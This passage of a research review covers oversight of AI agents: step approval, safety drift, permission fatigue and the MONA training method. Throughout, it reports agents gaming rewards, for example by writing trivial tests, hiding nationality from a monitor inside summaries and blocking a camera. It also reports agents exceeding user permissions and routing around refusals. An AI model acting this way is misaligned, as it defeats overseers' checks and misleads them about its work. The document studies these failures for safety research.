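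The fall in legitimate approvals from 91.7% to 85.8% amounts to seven requests out of 120, which could be chance. It could also mean that better-informed reviewers became a little too cautious. Only 20 unpaid volunteers used each interface, and half the requests they reviewed contained violations, a higher share than real reviewers see. Someone who sees one violation in a thousand requests may be much less attentive.

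### Missing information or local judgment?

The fall from 55.0% to 24.2% came from changing what the reviewers saw, not from ranking whole policies, because all four groups judged one action at a time. A reviewer who has only a short description lacks the full context. The aim "summary totals only" depends on the history, and Hugh can enforce it by judging each action separately if he knows that history. He approves a file of totals and refuses one that contains raw rows.

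Taken at face value, the results show that giving reviewers the facts removed 22.5 of the original 55 points, arranging the facts removed another 8.3, and 24.2 remained. Even the remaining 24.2 points are weak evidence against local judgment, because those reviewers had the user's rule and the relevant history on the screen and could have refused, but seem to have missed the connection. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with the log and the same number with the combined consequence. The study also cannot separate the effect of the log from that of the user's instructions, because the third interface added both at once.

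In a second experiment, Hossain and colleagues avoided the problem of human attention by using a monitoring program. It records which files come from which others and checks each proposed action against the user's restrictions. The program caught 69 of 80 cumulative violations. It caught 48 without the record of how files were related, and only 16 without any memory of earlier steps. Without the user's restrictions, it caught 30 and raised three times as many false alarms. The program judged single actions in every case, so it did worse entirely because of the missing information.

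They also let the program block actions by agents running on two small language models. In 120 runs that contained an attack, blocking reduced the number in which the agent did something forbidden from 52 to 6 with one model and from 58 to 7 with the other. Each agent also completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks.

The missing information can also be about what a command will do. A routine command to clear out temporary files can delete a program's source code if a script in the folder makes it do so. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested AI approvers on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command ran a tool that destroyed a file. Each task was paired with a harmless version that had the same request and command.

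| What the AI approver saw | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The command | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| The whole conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The whole conversation and the command's observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Showing the approver more of the conversation mainly made it more suspicious. It needed to see what commands did to tell the dangerous ones from the harmless ones, so Wu and colleagues first ran each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and undid it if the approver objected. When the approver saw the observed effects, even without the conversation, only 1.0% of dangerous tasks ended in harm and it blocked none of the harmless twins. When the approver's own model instead predicted the effects from the command and the files it referred to, harm also fell, to 3.9%, but the approver still blocked 61.8% of the twins. A trial run can't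 cover actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email, and it doesn't show what the agent will do next.

### Every step safe, the whole run unsafe

Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SAFETYDRIFT*, give the general problem a formal definition. An agent's run is a sequence of actions a₁, …, a_T. *Safety drift* occurs when

safe(a_t | context_t) = true for every step t

and yet the run as a whole violates a safety rule. In their example, an agent reads a confidential file, writes a summary and emails it to someone outside the company.

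Dhodapkar and Pishori use "context_t" to mean the immediate context, and even a careful judge who sees only that can easily approve every step of a leak. If the context includes the whole history and the judge knows the rule, the email is not safe, because it completes the violation. *SEAM* (2026), a set of tests for agents that operate a computer, uses a similar definition, in which the harm doesn't show in the user's instruction or on any single screen, but a careful reader who combines them can see it. The irreversible step in these tests is the final confirmation, so someone who remembered all the screens could still refuse in time.

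But refusing at the last moment can waste all the work that led up to it. To avoid this, Hugh would have to judge earlier steps by what Arthur was likely to do next. For some limits, such as a total risk budget, even the full history is not enough.

Dhodapkar and Pishori collected 357 runs of an AI agent on 40 simulated office and programming tasks. They labelled a run as a violation if the agent had handled sensitive data and then used the network in an irreversible way.

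| Type of task | Runs | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 | 100 |
| Handling data | 100 | 80 |
| System administration | 90 | 4 |
| Debugging code | 67 | 2 |

The labels came mostly from rules about which tools and files the agent had used, and these rules couldn't account for an email's contents. An agent that removed all private details before sending a summary would still count as a violator, so the 100% rate for communication tasks is probably too high.

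They then modelled each run as a *Markov chain* with five risk levels, from "safe" to "violated", in which the chance of moving to another level depends only on the current one. In communication tasks, an agent that had reached the second level had an 85% chance of a violation within five steps. In the two technical categories, the chance stayed below 5% from any level. A monitor based on these figures detected 94.7% of the violations in a separate set of 72 runs, on average 3.7 steps ahead, and raised false alarms on 11.8% of the safe runs. An AI judge that looked at one step at a time detected 52.6% of the violations, with false alarms on 38.2% of the safe runs. When it could also see the three previous actions, it detected 57.9%, with false alarms on 47.1%.

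This is weaker evidence for judging whole runs than it appears, because a much cruder method does about as well. Across all 357 runs, a monitor that flagged every communication and data-handling task from the outset and ignored the rest would catch 180 of the 186 violations (97%) and wrongly flag 20 of the 171 safe runs (12%). The real monitor had access to the type of task, so most of its success may come from that and not from following the agent's steps. It also used the same kind of rules that had produced the labels, while the AI judge had to decide for itself what counted as a violation. The evidence better supports the finding that a few recent actions are a poor substitute for the relevant history.

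### Too many requests

In the study of 80 volunteers, reviewers took more than twice as long per decision when given the full log, and a long task can involve hundreds of requests. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of the agent's permission requests.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. About 48% of survey respondents said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Even so, 22.4% want the agent to ask each time and refuse to give it blanket permission. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) draws on 290 user reports and finds that user review contributed to the problem in 105. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the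 request showed a command but not its effect on the user's files.

Approving single actions can also leave the agent unsure what the user wants. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that he had given an agent access to a whole workspace to change one project, and it changed others too. Another refused several requests, and the agent then stopped asking but continued the work another way. A refusal can mean "not this command" or "not this approach", and a yes-or-no button doesn't show which. An agent that takes the top-rated action in each context will try the next-best route unless the overseer rejects that too.

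Many AI developers, researchers and governments now accept that people can't approve every action in a long chain. They commonly propose requiring human approval only at certain points, based on how risky an action is and whether it can be undone, and relaxing the requirements for agents that prove reliable. This saves effort but doesn't by itself prevent cumulative failures. Copying invoice rows into a local file is easy to undo and looks harmless, so Hugh would probably hear nothing until Arthur asked to send the file. To judge that request, Hugh would need to know where the file's contents came from.

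### Rules written in advance

Hugh could instead settle some questions before Arthur starts. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who didn't work in software. Each supervised an AI assistant through the same simulated day of email, travel and personal errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven, such as booking a ride to the airport, were needed for the assigned tasks, and seven, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages, were *overreach*.

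One group approved or refused each action. For a second group, an AI model let eight actions run and referred the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. The third group first wrote rules for whether the assistant should act automatically, ask, or never act in each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

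| | Approved each action | Automated review | Wrote rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreach approved when the assistant asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time per person | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After statistical adjustment, the rule-writers blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who approved each action, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.1 to 32.1. They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with automated review, but this difference was no longer reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Nearly all the necessary actions went ahead in every group. The rule-writers had fewer requests to answer, but they didn't reliably save time once the time spent writing rules was included.

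The rules themselves caused little of the overreach. Participants wrote 140 rules and chose "ask" for 114 of them, "never" for 16 and "automatically" for 10. Of the 148 overreach actions that ran, participants had approved 133 by hand, and the other 15 ran automatically. An "ask" rule leaves the decision until the agent is about to act, so most of the overreach in the rule-writing group went through the same kind of local approval that the first group used.

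It is harder to explain why the rule-writers said yes so much more often. They were asked only about actions for which they had chosen "ask", so the two groups' approval rates cover somewhat different decisions. That can't be the whole explanation, because when all the overreach actions are counted, including those the rules settled, the rule-writers let 60% run and the first group let 40% run. Perhaps the rule-writers felt that their rules already protected them, or paid less attention to each request, but Yan's data aren't enough to tell.

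Some people also changed their minds. Before the simulated day, participants answered questions about similar actions. In 56 cases, a rule-writer answered "never", then chose "ask" for the category, and later faced the matching overreach action. The rule-writers approved the action in 24 of those cases. An assistant that held them to their first answers would have blocked all 56 actions. Whether it should have depends on whether those 24 approvals were lapses or sensible second thoughts. Yan counted an action as overreach if the assigned tasks didn't call for it, even if the participant was glad of it. For example, when the assistant asked whether it could call the airport to confirm the flight, all 31 rule-writers who received the request said yes.

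### Why standing rules are not a policy ranking

Nobody in Yan's study compared complete courses of action, so its result doesn't show that local approval works better than ranking whole policies. With four categories and three settings each, participants could choose from 3⁴ = 81 sets of rules. But the 18 actions could be allowed or refused in 2¹⁸ = 262,144 ways, even if every decision ignored what had happened before.

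Fixed rules couldn't produce the best of those combinations. A participant who wanted to send the dinner host a reply but not publish a post about the trip had to set one rule for both sending and publishing, and either "automatically" or "never" would get one of the two wrong. Spending and deleting had the same problem. The rule-writer has to treat different actions alike, as an agent with limited memory does. Setting all four categories to "never" would have stopped all seven overreach actions but also six of the eleven necessary ones, so it was reasonable to choose "ask" for categories that contained both kinds.

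The coarse categories don't explain everything, though. Both actions that involved private information were overreach, so "never" would have blocked them without blocking any acceptable actions in that category. Only 10 of the 35 rule-writers chose it, while 23 chose "ask" and 2 chose "automatically". If all 35 had chosen "never" for this category and nothing else had changed, the group would have blocked 54% of the overreach instead of 40%, still less than the group that approved each action did. The participants didn't know which actions were coming, so they may have thought it prudent to keep the decision open. Yan describes the result as a gap between having a preference and committing to it. A policy ranking requires that commitment, because the policy ranked first has to specify what happens in each context.

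Standing rules can also fail even when everyone sticks to them. Suppose Hugh wants one new kettle and gives each of two copies of the agent Arthur permission to buy one. Both copies obey their rules, and Hugh gets two kettles. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes this problem and proposes a shared reservation, so that one agent's purchase uses up the permission for both. This works because the second copy's context then includes what the first has done.

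### Approving a plan

Approving a plan before the agent starts is closer to ranking policies, but a plan usually lists steps for the events the agent expects and leaves out most of the other contexts it might reach.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) compared the two kinds of supervision directly. In the study, 248 people used an AI assistant for six everyday tasks, including card payments and travel bookings. The share of tasks with a correct result was 47% for people who could only edit the assistant's plan, 53% for those who could only intervene as it carried out each step, 56% for those who could do both, and 54% for those who could do neither. None of these differences was statistically reliable.

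Editing the plan and intervening in its steps helped with different faults. In one task, the assistant's plan combined two actions in one step, and the assistant then missed a payment. Nobody got a correct result without editing the plan, while 10–13% of those who could edit it did. In another task, the plan was sound, but the assistant tended to pick an itinerary that didn't meet the requirements. There, 22–23% of people who could intervene in the steps got a correct result, compared with 3–6% of those who couldn't. In all three tasks where the original plan was perfect, editing lowered its average quality. Where the plan was flawed, many people trusted it anyway because it looked plausible.

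People also sometimes approve plans without reading them closely. Felder, Cena and Chen (2026), in *WAYPOINT*, interviewed ten software practitioners about the plans that coding agents write for them. Six described skimming plans, limiting their time on them or passing them through, and five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they expected to check the result or could undo it. Felder and colleagues then built a tool that lets a developer question the agent's assumptions and state how to test the finished work. In a trial with 16 developers, users reported more control over the agent's intended work and spent longer reviewing it. But an agent may not follow even a carefully reviewed plan. Liu and colleagues, whose work Felder and colleagues cite, examined 16,991 runs by programming agents and found that the agents often departed from the plans they had received.

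## Training AI on step approval or on whole-episode reward

The agents in these studies had finished training before people used them. A developer can also use verdicts like Hugh's as rewards during training, to shape what the agent later tends to do. Training can favour the policy that earns the most reward over an *episode* (one complete attempt at a task), or it can favour each action that earns approval on its own.

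### How a search for reward goes wrong

Ordinary reinforcement learning scores each policy by its average total reward per episode and searches for the highest-scoring one. If the reward matched Hugh's wishes exactly, that would be the policy he wanted. Rewards seldom match that well, and a thorough search tends to find policies that score higher than the one Hugh prefers by exploiting the mismatch.

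Suppose Hugh is training Arthur to do household accounts. Hugh has no time to go through them himself, so Arthur first writes a checklist for judging the accounts and then does them. Hugh gives the checklist up to 1 point for accuracy. The accounts earn up to 1 point for passing the checks, minus 0.3 if Arthur takes the time to work carefully.

| Checklist | Accounts | Checklist score | Accounts score | Total |
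|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | Careful | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Thorough | Careless | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Easy | Careful | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| Easy | Careless | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

Hugh wants a thorough checklist and careful accounts, which give a total of 1.6, but an easy checklist and careless accounts give 1.8. Careless accounts alone lower the total to 1.1, and an easy checklist alone lowers it to 1.5.

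Farquhar and colleagues call this *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an undesired strategy earns a high total reward and at least two of its steps are necessary for that reward but not sufficient alone. In *single-step reward hacking*, one undesired action earns a high reward immediately, as when a chatbot flatters a user who is rating its answers.

They expect multi-step hacking to be harder to detect. A longer sequence allows more strategies, and its early steps can weaken the evaluation of later ones. It can also take the agent into situations no person has seen before. An overseer who sees a strange but high-scoring strategy there may not be able to tell whether it is brilliant or exploits a flaw in the reward.

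The usual remedy for bad behaviour is to change the reward, but this works only if somebody notices the behaviour. Adding a monitor's verdict to the reward can make matters worse, because the agent may learn to do the same thing undetected. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which selects for resistant bacteria.

More reinforcement learning seems to go with more reward hacking. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares two related DeepSeek models on the same multi-step tasks using software tools. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had extra reinforcement learning, exploited the scoring far more often than DeepSeek-V3.

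### Who looks ahead

Farquhar and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, propose training each action only on its own reward. They call the method MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. The difference from ordinary reinforcement learning is in what the training maximises when the agent chooses an action a in state sᵢ:

| | Quantity to maximise | Who looks ahead |
|---|---|---|
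| Ordinary reinforcement learning | r(sᵢ, a) + E[γ r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ² r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + …] | The training algorithm |
| MONA | r^I(sᵢ, a) + r^A(sᵢ, a) | The overseer |

Here r is the reward for a step, γ is the discount factor, and E is the average over possible futures. In MONA's objective, r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects.

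Ordinary training teaches plans by passing later rewards back to the actions that made them possible, so an easy checklist gets credit for the points that careless accounts later earn. MONA doesn't pass rewards back, so a step gets credit for future benefits only through Hugh's forecast of them. Arthur can still learn long plans, but training encourages a step only if Hugh can see why it would help.

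In the accounts example, MONA favours the thorough checklist, which scores 0.9 against 0.8, and then careful work given that checklist, which scores 0.7 against 0.2. Arthur earns a total of 1.6 instead of 1.8, but he does what Hugh wanted.

Rating every step is not enough, because ordinary reinforcement learning can use the same ratings and still maximise their sum. Christiano warned against this design when he proposed approval-directed agents. In the interview *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Filan asked Lindner, who co-wrote the MONA paper, how the method differs from "process supervision". Lindner replied that the term once meant something like MONA but now usually means rewarding individual steps and optimising the sum of those rewards. Training a chatbot on people's ratings of single responses, by contrast, is already close to MONA.

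Farquhar and colleagues prove that if r^A is the reward an expert could be expected to earn by taking over after the action, MONA amounts to one round of policy iteration starting from the expert's policy. MONA therefore does at least as well as the expert and can improve on an agent that merely imitates the expert. They also prove that if r^A is instead the reward the best possible policy would earn from there, MONA finds an optimal policy.

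"Best" here means best by the given reward. If Hugh perfectly predicted the flawed scores in the accounts example, he would value the easy checklist at 1.8 (0.8 + 1.0) and the thorough one at 1.6 (0.9 + 0.7). Training with MONA would then lead Arthur back to the easy checklist. The protection depends on Hugh's forecast leaving out rewards from strategies he wouldn't endorse.

### Which states the agent has reason to control

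Farquhar and colleagues state MONA's effect formally using a *causal influence diagram*, which has an arrow wherever one quantity directly affects another. An agent has a *control incentive* on a quantity if it could better achieve its own objective by controlling that quantity. In a diagram with a single decision, such an incentive can exist only if a chain of arrows runs from the decision, through that quantity, to something that counts toward the objective.

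Write sᵢ for the state that action aᵢ directly affects and T for the last step. Their theorem is that, when taking action aᵢ:

- An ordinary agent has a control incentive on every state sᵢ, …, s_T and every reward rᵢ, …, r_T.
- A MONA agent has a control incentive on sᵢ, r^I_i and r^A_i, but on no later state or reward.

For the ordinary agent, arrows run from the action aᵢ to the state sᵢ, on through the later states, and from each state to its reward. All those rewards count, so the agent has a reason to influence everything along the way. For the MONA agent, only the immediate reward and the approval for this step count. The action still affects later states, but those states affect neither the immediate reward nor the approval.

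The proof relies on the diagram having no arrow from later states to the approval. If the overseer waits to see what happens before approving, that arrow exists, and the agent has an incentive to control what happens. Even under the theorem's assumptions, the agent has an incentive to influence r^A_i itself, for example by making the overseer think an action is more useful than it is.

A MONA agent is in some ways like a series of agents that each act once. A reader of the announcement compared this to economic models in which each generation pursues its own welfare and may undo or restrict what the others do. Farquhar and colleagues accept the comparison. They hope the overseer's forecasts will keep the steps directed at the same goal, but say a bad enough overseer could produce such conflicts.

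### Tests, loans and a camera

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks. Both kinds of agent got the same reward for each step and differed only in whether training passed later rewards back to earlier actions. The two language tasks used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a model from 2024, and each had only two steps.

In the programming task, the agent read a problem, wrote ten tests for a solution, and then wrote the solution. Another copy of the model scored the tests for being valid and correct, but was not asked whether they covered the whole problem. The solution was scored on the share of the agent's own tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. They trained it on 649 problems and kept 500 for evaluation.

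The ordinary agent learned to write tests that were correct but far too easy. After about 500 training steps, it typically repeated one trivial test ten times and wrote a wrong program that passed it. It earned more reward than the MONA agent but did much worse on good tests that neither agent had trained on. The pattern held across ten training runs of each method.

The score for the tests carried only a tenth of the weight of the score for the program, so an ordinary agent using this strategy could give up a little reward on the tests to gain much more on the program. The weight makes no difference under MONA, which optimizes each step's score separately.

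In the loan task, the agent summarised a fictional loan application and then accepted or rejected it based only on the summary. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. The researchers built the data so that cash flow predicted the right decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. A right decision earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

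The MONA agent reached about this level and the ordinary agent went well above it, although the monitor penalised almost nothing in either agent's summaries. When the researchers changed only the nationality in each application, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply and the MONA agent's hardly moved. The ordinary agent had learned to convey nationality indirectly in the summary and use it in the decision. These results come from five training runs of each method.

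The third task was a game on a four-by-four grid. The agent had to push one of two boxes into a hole. It received a reward of 1 for each box and lost 0.01 for each move. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, but an agent that blocked the camera with a box could push both into the hole and collect both rewards. For approval, the researchers used each position's value under a policy that did the task as intended.

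In this game, the researchers varied the *optimization horizon*, the number of steps over which training adds up rewards. At a horizon of one step, which is MONA, the agent pushed in a single box as intended. As the horizon grew, the agent increasingly learned to block the camera. When the researchers changed the game so that blocking the camera took more boxes, the hacking appeared only at longer horizons.

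Farquhar and colleagues also added random noise to the approval. With noisier approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise, there was some horizon at which it did well without hacking. The researchers could choose that horizon easily because they could recognise the hack in their game. A developer who doesn't know what the hack looks like would have to guess, and the researchers recommend guessing conservatively.

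Without approval, agents with short horizons often failed at the task, but they hacked less than those with very noisy approval. This fits the idea that short-sighted training makes agents safer, while approval helps them do the task well. In another run, training started from an agent that always blocked the camera, and MONA taught it to stop. MONA can therefore remove a hack that an agent has already learned, as well as keep an agent from discovering it.

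### What the step ratings left to chance

Filan doubted that the programming result showed as much as it seemed to. If the rater cares only about correctness, easy tests score as well as thorough ones, so MONA doesn't favor either. In the accounts example, suppose Hugh gave both checklists 0.9. If Arthur happened to write the easy one, careless accounts would be the top-rated second step, and Hugh would get the hack even though no one planned it.

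Lindner agreed that a tie would leave the choice to the model's existing tendencies. He thought the rater had probably broken the tie, since it seemed to rate broader tests higher even though its instructions mentioned only correctness. He considered this realistic, because a human overseer would also find ten copies of one test odd. The comparison between the methods is still valid, since both agents had the same rater. But MONA's good tests depended on the overseer having at least a vague sense of what would be useful later.

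In the loan task, nothing rewarded the MONA agent for putting useful information in its summary, yet it made good decisions from that summary. Lindner attributed this to the model's habits, and noted that the applications were short, with perhaps five to ten relevant facts. With a longer document, the agent might be more likely to leave out useful information.

A few months after publishing the paper, Farquhar and colleagues added further results, including a check that the loan strategy really took two steps. They gave the agent's summaries to an untrained copy of the model and compared its decisions with the agent's. Early in ordinary training, the agent had little advantage over the copy, so it was mostly exploiting how the untrained model already responded to summaries. Later its advantage grew, which suggests that it had learned to coordinate the two steps.

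They also reported that in one loan experiment they had accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, so the agent earned a reward for mentioning nationality. The agent still conveyed nationality indirectly instead of mentioning it. They suspect that the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training. So the experiment shows that ordinary reinforcement learning can produce hidden reasoning, but it doesn't show that the monitor's penalty caused the hiding.

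Another task, in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, gave inconclusive results. The researchers expected ordinary reinforcement learning to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried such arrangements but went back to normal bidding, as they did under MONA. The researchers blame the training setup, which was more complicated than in the other tasks.

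### When approval follows the outcome

The most telling result came from changing how the overseer calculated approval in the loan task. The researchers gave the summary to a *frozen* copy of the model, which training no longer changed, instead of having the overseer judge it. The copy made the loan decision, and the reward for that decision was used as the summary's approval.

Reward hacking returned in this setup, even though training still covered only one step and the agent gained nothing from cooperating with its own later self. The agent learned to write summaries whose tone influenced the frozen copy's decision according to nationality, so the frozen copy played the role that the agent's later self had played before.

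Short-sighted training is therefore not enough. The approval must also come from someone's judgment of whether the step makes sense, independent of the score the step eventually leads to.

An accurate forecast helped in the boiler example because Hugh also judged the final results correctly. His first rating there was accurate only if he assumed what Arthur would really do next. The same kind of forecast would help him with the checklist if he could see that an easy one would lead to careless accounts, and judged those accounts by his real wishes. The frozen copy continues the episode accurately but scores the result by the flawed reward, so greater accuracy only brings more of the flaw into the approval.

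### Six ways to construct approval

Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to construct approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe. They differ mainly in the continuation they assume:

| How the overseer rates an action | Continuation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Imagines finishing the task personally | The overseer's own actions, imagined | Excludes plans the overseer couldn't complete |
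| Predicts the action's usefulness if the agent carries on | The agent's actions, imagined | Misses benefits the overseer can't foresee |
| Asks a stronger predictor | Whatever the predictor expects | The predictor may not mention that a good score comes from a hack |
| Finishes the task personally and uses the reward | The overseer's actual actions | The agent may lead the overseer to complete a hack |
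| Has the agent finish the task in a simulator | The agent's simulated actions | Hacks that work in the simulator return |
| Has the agent finish the task in reality | The agent's actual actions | This is ordinary reinforcement learning |

Their main language experiments used the overseer's prediction of how useful an action would be if the agent continued. They expect this to be the right choice in many cases, because people can often judge a plan they couldn't have thought of or carried out. The frozen copy most closely resembles the overseer who finishes the task and uses the reward.

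A stronger predictor could be a research team or a prediction market, where people bet on what will happen. Farquhar and colleagues listed a prediction market among the acceptable sources of approval in their announcement. The paper is more cautious, and they later took a stricter position, because traders can predict a score correctly without caring how the agent gets it. In the loan task, traders who noticed nationality hidden in a summary would correctly bet on a high reward, and the overseer would approve the summary without knowing why they bet that way.

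Filan worked out that this is dangerous when an overseer foresees the high score but not the bad way of getting it. He won't reward the step that leads to the score if he doesn't foresee the score, and he will object if he foresees both. For example, Hugh may be able to tell that a company Arthur wants to set up would make money, but not that it would do so by cheating its customers. Lindner thinks this combination is uncommon when people think through a plan themselves, but accepts that it could happen with a prediction market.

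### What MONA leaves unsolved

MONA does not prevent single-step reward hacking. In the programming task, the agent sometimes wrote a program that recognised the listed test cases and returned the expected answers without solving the problem. The penalty for length, which is not part of MONA, made this a poor strategy.

Work on other training methods shows that step ratings can mislead even when each is correct. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) describes small language models that earned a reward for each sentence of reasoning that was faithful to a source text. The models learned to write faithful sentences that added nothing. The remedy was to penalize each sentence according to how closely it resembled an earlier one, so the rater had to consider the earlier sentences too.

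*Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares a judge's verdicts on individual steps with the final answers to problems from a 2025 mathematics competition. One model gave four wrong answers in which the judge had marked every step as correct, and two right answers that contained faulty steps. The judge saw the preceding steps when it assessed each one.

MONA also misses good strategies that the overseer can't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players first thought it was a blunder but later recognised it as brilliant. AlphaGo could find the move because winning at Go is a perfectly specified goal. MONA probably wouldn't have taught the program this move, because a human forecaster would have seen no reason to reward it.

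Filan, who follows computer Go, doubts that move 37 is the best example. He recalls that Lee and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it, so strong players might have approved it after some thought. He finds some openings discovered by Go programs to be more convincing examples, because people had to follow them for several moves to see why they worked. To test how much is lost by training on approval, he suggests training a Go program with a strong amateur's estimate of each position as the approval signal and seeing how far it surpasses the amateur.

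Lindner expects MONA to allow agents well beyond human level in some fields, because judging an idea is often easier than inventing it. When he reads a student's research proposal, he can often recognise a very good idea that he wouldn't have had himself. But an agent trained with MONA will almost always earn less measured reward than one trained to maximise that reward, so using MONA makes sense only when the overseer distrusts the measure.

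Richard Ngo raised a different objection in a 2020 essay against myopic training. Filan retells his example of an AI writing a book. After the first paragraph, the overseer imagines the finished book. It would be propaganda for AI, but the overseer either doesn't realise this or likes that it would sell, and so approves the paragraph. That approval rewards a step towards the kind of hack MONA was meant to prevent. Lindner accepts that such a policy could earn the most approval, but thinks training is unlikely to reach it, because each small change towards it would also have to look good to the overseer.

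Ngo also questions whether short-sighted training produces short-sighted agents. A reward makes some behaviour more likely, but it doesn't determine why the agent behaves that way. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin at the right-hand end of each level of a game. The agent learned to run to the right whether or not the coin was there. Similarly, an agent that earned approval one step at a time might acquire a long-term aim and take a step that commits its later selves to that aim.

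Farquhar and colleagues consider this concern reasonable. MONA's rewards give an agent no reason to form such a plan, but they don't prevent it from having one for other reasons. Their theorem is about what the training objective encourages, so it can't show what goals a particular trained model will have.

### How large a step should be

This protection depends on what counts as a step. Farquhar and colleagues treat a step as ending when the agent gets a reward or a response from its environment that it could react to. A message in a conversation is one natural step. If a step is long enough to contain a whole plan, the protection disappears.

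They advise developers to make each step as large as the overseer can judge accurately, but safely smaller than the amount of work in which the agent could do unacceptable harm. Lindner adds that the agent shouldn't be able to set up anything irreversible within one step. His example is a research agent that works for an hour before somebody judges its approach, instead of a day before somebody judges the result.

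Very small steps are also hard to rate. Hugh would find it hard to say how much one click brings him closer to a restaurant booking. In the discussion of the announcement, Rohin Shah, MONA's senior author, recommended treating about a hundred clicks as one step. Smaller steps also require more ratings, and *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, says that rating steps accurately takes expertise and careful work. It also warns that every component added to a reward gives the agent something new to exploit.

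Shah would also let the overseer see the immediate result of an action before rating it, which he expects to prevent many simple errors. This relaxes the rule against using outcomes by only one step. Seeing what a command did also helped the AI approvers that Wu and colleagues tested.

Occasional mistakes needn't make the agent useless either. If Hugh carelessly approves a click on the menu when Arthur should be booking a table, Arthur's best next step is to go back, and Hugh can approve that. Shah expects an agent with such an overseer to be somewhat inefficient but still useful. But the mistakes have to be reversible, unlike a slip on the tightrope.

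A developer can also keep the step size fixed and train the agent on the sum of rewards over a few steps, using the overseer's approval for everything after that. A longer horizon usually makes the agent more capable and gives it more opportunity to hack, but neither effect is certain. Farquhar and colleagues construct a three-step problem in which an agent earns 91 with a one-step horizon and −91 with a two-step horizon. An agent can also begin a long hack by chance because the first steps happen to look good in the short term, and then need only a few steps of foresight to finish it.

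The horizon matters for ordinary reinforcement learning as well. In an interview published as *rohin shah on agi safety*, Shah says he expects developers to train agents over a week or a month at most. He thinks such an agent would by default learn to seek reward within that period. He thinks much longer-term ambitions are possible but less likely.

### Attempts to go further

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) returned to the game with the camera. Heath first confirmed the original results from the researchers' released data, without repeating the full training. The ordinary agent blocked the camera and pushed in both boxes in 91.5% of cases and did the task as intended in 7.7%. The MONA agent never hacked, and did the task as intended in 99.9%.

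The MONA agent in that comparison had perfect approval, which no real overseer could give. Heath replaced it with approval calculated from two simple statistical models. One estimated the probability that an action would lead to the intended behaviour, the other estimated the probability that it would lead to hacking, and the approval was the first estimate minus the second.

In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath warns that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack, so weak training, rather than MONA, may explain the absence of hacking. This run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and Heath ran most settings only once. With a longer run, the agent might do the task as intended more often, or it might start hacking again.

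Heath's approval also needs examples of hacking to learn from, but MONA's main appeal is that the overseer doesn't have to recognise the hack. The experiment is therefore more useful as a first test of imperfect approval than as a model of an overseer who doesn't know what to look for.

There seems to be no published test of MONA on a more recent language model. Lindner said that he and his colleagues had wanted more realistic tasks but couldn't get multi-step reinforcement learning to work well enough on the models they had. He expects this to be much easier now. Shah said in the discussion of the announcement that the main researchers had moved on to other work. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) describes MONA's purpose but reports no new experiment.

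The problem MONA addresses persists. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) collects recent cases of AI agents trying to cheat on tasks, including some that looked for another route when developers blocked the first. When Farquhar and colleagues published MONA, they advised against using it on the systems of the day, whose hacks people could still detect and correct. They meant it for agents whose strategies people can no longer follow. Nobody has yet shown how much useful work such an agent could do if it had to earn approval for every step.
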